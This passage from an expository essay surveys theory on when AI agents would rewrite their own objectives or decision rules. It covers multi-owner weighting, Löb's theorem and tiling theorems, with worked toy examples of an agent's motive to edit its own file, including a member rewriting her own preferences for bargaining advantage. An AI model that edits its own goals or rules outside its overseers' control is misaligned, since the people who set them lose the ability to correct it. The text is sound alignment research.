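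This has the same form as Critch and Russell's rule, which multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to the agent's observations. Both rules keep the agent following the plan that scored best at the start. If the owners differ in both patience and beliefs, the agent has to multiply each weight by both factors. An agent that starts with fixed weights and can edit its file has a motive to install such a rule.

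This consistency puts Bob at a disadvantage later. After ten months, Alice's weight is 357 times his. He had little reason to object at the start, when he hardly cared about events ten months away, but he will care about them when they arrive. Pitis describes this as a dictatorship of the first period and argues that people shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences forever.

He suggests two compromises. The agent could periodically reset the weights, or it could mix the accumulated weights with the members' current ones at each step. He tests the mixture on an agent whose taste for play changes over the first ten steps, until it values play only as an occasional treat.

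| Share given to accumulated weights | What the agent does | Value by the first day's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With a share of 0.98, the agent eventually follows its new preferences, and the first day's planner loses almost nothing. The planner would still gain 0.002 by deleting the mixture from the file, so the compromise lasts only if making the edit would lose it more than 0.002. Pitis also leaves open how to choose the joint discount factor, which he regards as an ethical question.

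### An edit that both owners would sign

Differences in the owners' beliefs give the agent a similar motive to rewrite itself if it updates its own beliefs but keeps the owners' weights fixed. In Critch and Russell's cake example, the agent can split a cake between the owners or give all of it to one of them depending on the cake's colour. A share of the split cake is worth 20 to each owner, and the whole cake is worth 30. Each owner expects 27 from the bet on colour because each thinks the colour will probably favour them.

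With both weights at 1, the scores depend on whose beliefs the agent uses.

| Agent and time | Split | Whole cake by colour |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own even odds, before seeing the cake | 40 | 30 |
| Adds up each owner's own expectation, before seeing the cake | 40 | 54 |
| Either agent, after seeing the cake | 40 | 30 |

The agent that adds up the owners' expectations wants the bet beforehand and knows it will split the cake afterwards, so it has a motive to write the bet into its file or to replace its fixed weights with shifting ones. The agent with its own beliefs prefers to split the cake at both times, so it has no such motive.

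Alice and Bob both want the bet, so they will edit the file if they can do so by agreement. Even an amendment rule that requires unanimity allows this edit. If Alice and Bob are parts of the agent, their agreement to edit the file is a self-modification.

Keeping the weights fixed while updating beliefs protects the owners from wasteful bets and from control by whoever has the faster computer. A designer who chooses this design for those reasons can't also let the owners amend the weights whenever they agree. Before asking whether the design is stable, she has to specify who may edit the file and which edits they may make, because Alice, if she could edit it alone, would raise her own weight under almost any design.

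### Löb's theorem

Now suppose the objective never changes and the agent must decide whether to leave future choices to a later version of itself. The later version will have calculated more, so the agent can't know now what that version will choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 for agents that act only on proofs.

Suppose the van agent adopts a timetable only if it can prove, in some theory T that includes arithmetic, that the timetable is safe, meaning that no clinic will run out of medicine. The agent is considering replacing itself with a faster program that follows the same rule. The agent knows that the new program will adopt timetable 17 only if T proves that timetable 17 is safe. To approve the program, it must also show that if T proves that timetable 17 is safe, then timetable 17 is safe.

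That looks harmless, but by Löb's theorem T can prove it only if T can already prove that timetable 17 is safe. In general, if T proves "if A is provable, then A", where "provable" means provable in T, then T proves A. The proof uses a statement about its own provability:

1. Assume that T proves "if A is provable, then A".
2. Gödel's methods allow us to write a statement S that T proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then A".
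3. Suppose S is provable. Then T proves "if S is provable, then A". T can also check the proof of S, so it proves "S is provable". Combining these, it proves A.
4. T can carry out the reasoning in step 3 itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then A is provable". With step 1, this gives "if S is provable, then A", which is equivalent to S. So T proves S.
5. T can check this proof as well, so it proves "S is provable", and therefore A.

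The agent therefore faces a problem called the Löbian obstacle. It could approve the new program only by first proving that every timetable the program might adopt is safe, which would make the extra speed useless. It could instead approve a program that relies on a weaker theory, if T can prove that everything the weaker theory proves about safety is true. But that program would need a still weaker theory for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

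Demski and colleagues start from Stuart Armstrong's observation, also from 2013, that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. An agent can think that timetable 17 is probably safe if its successor comes to think so, without already thinking that it is probably safe. Logical inductors trust their own later prices in roughly this way. Armstrong didn't prove that any particular agent would keep its design.

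### Tiling theorems

Demski and colleagues say that one decision maker trusts another if it wouldn't want to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties trusts its later selves in this sense. Trust always depends on which modifications are possible. A single property rarely tiles alone, because the reasons for keeping it usually depend on the rest of the design.

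Some well-known decision theories fail this test. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicts that you will leave behind an open box containing a thousand dollars. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action causes, so it takes both boxes, since the predictor has already made her prediction. But if the agent learned of the problem before the prediction, it would want to rewrite itself to take only the closed box. Similarly, a group that uses plurality voting to choose a voting rule sometimes chooses a different one.

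In the model, a policy is a table that lists one action for every possible observation, which includes the agent's memory. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they overwrite specific entries in the table. Each of these is paired with an action that looks the same from outside but leaves the table unchanged. For example, if the self-modifying action is a robot rewiring itself with a soldering iron, the paired action is the robot pretending to do so.

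A self-modifying policy's effective policy is the table that results from replacing each self-modifying action with its double and writing the new entries directly into the table. Suppose the van agent's entry for Tuesday reads "clinics", and its policy is to change that entry to "schools" on Monday. Its effective policy is to pretend to edit the file on Monday and do the school job on Tuesday. The model assumes that this procedure always ends in one definite table and that every edit works. Demski later replaced it with a model in which any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation.

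The easiest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, a version of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory that compares whole policies and picks the one with the highest expected utility under the agent's starting beliefs. The theorem assumes fairness, meaning that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. For example, an environment is unfair if it gives agents less utility for being written in a particular programming language. Given fairness, a self-modifying policy has the same expected utility as its effective version, which contains no self-modification, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

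Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single computation picks every action, leaving no later choice for the agent to trust. Under the Vingean principle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had proposed, a theorem of this kind should allow for an agent that can't predict what its later self will do. The van agent would violate this principle if it had to decide, before starting work, how to respond to every possible result of every calculation.

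### Deciding one case at a time

UDT 1.0, Dai's earlier version, is closer to what a real agent could do. It chooses an action only for the current observation, still judges that action by its starting beliefs, and may be unsure what it will do in other situations.

The drawback is that it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice. Before the second press, someone erases its memory of the first and tells it that this is the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability p to having pressed red the first time, the expected payoff in dollars is 5p for red and 10(1 − p) for green. It therefore presses red if p is above two thirds, even though a policy of always pressing green is better. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself to use UDT 1.1.

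A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude these cases. Demski and colleagues first exclude them by assuming that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good. The theorem then follows immediately, but they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it assumes the trust that the theorem is meant to explain.

Their main theorem uses five narrower assumptions:

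- Limited self-modification: each edit changes exactly one entry in the table, which isn't the entry for the present decision, and doesn't force a further edit.
- Fine-grained fairness: making an edit is worth the same as pretending to make it, supposing the later entry already says what the edit would have written.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that each of its choices will be whichever action its rule scores highest, though it needn't know which action that is.
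- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair of present and later actions.
- Faith in joint argmax: supposing only that the later action will be "whichever one belongs to the best pair", the agent expects at least as much as it would from the best pair with both actions named.

Suppose that on Monday the van agent considers an edit that forces it to choose the clinics on Tuesday. By fairness, this is worth the same as pretending to edit the file when Tuesday's entry is already "clinics". That can't be worth more than the best combination of a Monday action that isn't an edit and a Tuesday action. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects at least as much as that combination is worth if it supposes only that it will take the combination's Tuesday action. By action coordination, that is the action that will look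 best on Tuesday by itself. The agent already knows that it will take that action, so supposing it adds nothing, and the expected value is just that of the best Monday action that isn't an edit. The edit therefore can't be strictly better than that Monday action.

This proof satisfies most of the Vingean principle, since the agent never learns what it will do on Tuesday. The weak point is the last assumption, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

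In a simplified version of the van case, the route has an even chance of existing. Choosing the clinics now is worth 7 in total, and waiting for a reliable calculation is worth 8. But suppose the agent thinks the calculation has a probability e of giving the wrong answer, whichever answer is right. A wrong answer leads to the schools if the route exists, worth 6, or to partial clinic service if it doesn't, worth 4. Leaving the choice open is then worth 8 − 3e, which is less than 7 if e is above one third. In that case, the agent would do better to write "clinics" into Tuesday's entry and ignore the calculation, even if it knows exactly what rule its later self will follow.

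The paper lists other weaknesses. Its limits on self-modification are severe, and although later work is expected to relax them, some will probably remain for agents that learn, because these agents can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in any finite time. The proof also needs an agent that can form expectations about its own expectations. A known framework handles such self-reference without contradiction, but no practical program can implement it. The paper includes a conjecture that a version for logical inductors would need further conditions, such as that the estimate of a sum should match the sum of the estimates. For the basic inductor, this is guaranteed only in the long run.

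### Learning to trust a later choice

An undated follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the troublesome assumption. It first shows that if the agent undervalues its unknown later choice by at most some amount, its motive for an edit is at most that same amount. In the van example with e at 0.4, leaving the choice open is worth 6.8, so the motive is 0.2.

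The follow-up next considers a learning agent that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer described in 2023. The agent tests hypotheses, each of which recommends actions and predicts their rewards. If following a hypothesis brings at least the rewards it predicts, the agent must not keep expecting less than that. In the long run, the agent's expected rewards must also not exceed its actual rewards on average. When it repeatedly faces the same kind of decision, its average loss relative to the best available choice shrinks. The follow-up argues that its average incentive to modify itself therefore shrinks towards zero.

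This argument still requires fairness and edits that each change only one entry. It also requires either that the agent's actions in different situations are independent, or that the agent commits to exploring, trying every combination of actions infinitely often but ever more rarely. The agent can learn what an irreversible edit is worth without making it, because by fairness it can take the double and the forced action instead. An agent that faces a decision only once can't learn this way. The argument also relies on some of the extra conditions for logical inductors that Demski and colleagues only conjectured would be enough.

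A vanishing average is a weak guarantee, because the motive can keep returning at full strength. Suppose an agent has a motive worth 1 to edit its file on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and no motive on other days. After 10,000 days, it has had the motive on 100 of them, so the average is 0.01. But an edit made on any of those 100 days could stay in the file.

### Joint agents

Applying these theorems to a joint agent takes an inference, because none of them is stated for an agent with members. Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal agent acts like a single expected-utility maximiser that is unsure whether an imaginary coin landed "Alice" or "Bob". If the agent uses this mixture of Alice's and Bob's beliefs as its starting beliefs and chooses its whole policy at once, it is a case of UDT 1.1. Given fairness, it then has no motive to edit its weights, its rule for changing them or anything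 else. The result also holds for a merged agent with fixed weights if its owners have the same beliefs and discount factors.

Fairness is a stronger assumption when members can read each other's code. In an earlier example, Alice rewrote herself to care only about cake beyond the first 60 per cent, and the Nash solution then gave her 80 per cent of the cake. She gained because an inspector found that her preferences had really changed. If she had only behaved as though they had changed, the inspector would have found her old preferences and she would have got half. Editing herself gets her more cake than pretending to, so the theorem doesn't apply and she has a motive to rewrite herself.

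Bargaining can also leave an agent with two standards for judging edits. Demski's *Geometric UDT* develops his suggestion that an agent's hypotheses about what is valuable should bargain with one another. If they don't agree, the agent defaults to the policy of an ordinary agent that updates on evidence. If they do agree, it chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that default.

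In the example of rainbows, worth 100 per world, and puppies, worth 90, the default is to act on whichever hypothesis turns out to be true. When both possible worlds count equally under each hypothesis, any change that improves the outcome by one hypothesis's measure worsens it by the other's, so the agent keeps the default. But at the agent's actual odds, which are even, making rainbows everywhere scores 100 and the default scores 95. If the agent judges edits by those odds, it has a motive to delete the bargain.

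Demski points out that the bargained policy does maximise expected utility under some starting odds, but not the agent's actual odds. A probability of 10/19 for the puppy hypothesis makes the default as good as any other policy. The designer therefore has to make the agent use the bargained odds to judge edits to itself as well as to act. A commenter objected that rainbows everywhere is the right answer if even odds describe what the agent values. Demski accepts this, but his concern is an agent that is unsure which of the two hypotheses describes its true values. The method also has trouble when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite utilities. No change can be an improvement under both, so the product of the gains can't rise above zero, even when the change would be an improvement under every other hypothesis.

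No theorem yet covers members who have separate beliefs and are still uncertain about mathematics. If Alice and Bob each rely on their own logical inductor, the agent has to estimate its later choices from two sets of probabilities, and neither inductor necessarily trusts the other. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* leaves open even the simpler case of a successor that runs its own inductor. The main question in *Abram Demski*, MATS's description of his research at its AI safety training programme, is when one learning process with limited rationality should come to trust another.

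In the vans example, such a disagreement could change whether the agent rewrites itself. Suppose both owners give the route even odds, but Alice thinks the calculation has a 50 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer, while Bob thinks it is perfectly reliable. If the agent waits for the result, Alice expects 3.5 and Bob expects 3, a total of 6.5. If it commits to the clinics now, Alice expects 7 and Bob expects 0, a total of 7. With both weights at 1, the agent would therefore write "clinics" into its file. If it used Bob's opinion of the calculation for both owners, the total for waiting would be 8, and it would leave the file alone. The owners could narrow the disagreement by first testing the program on maps whose answers they already know.
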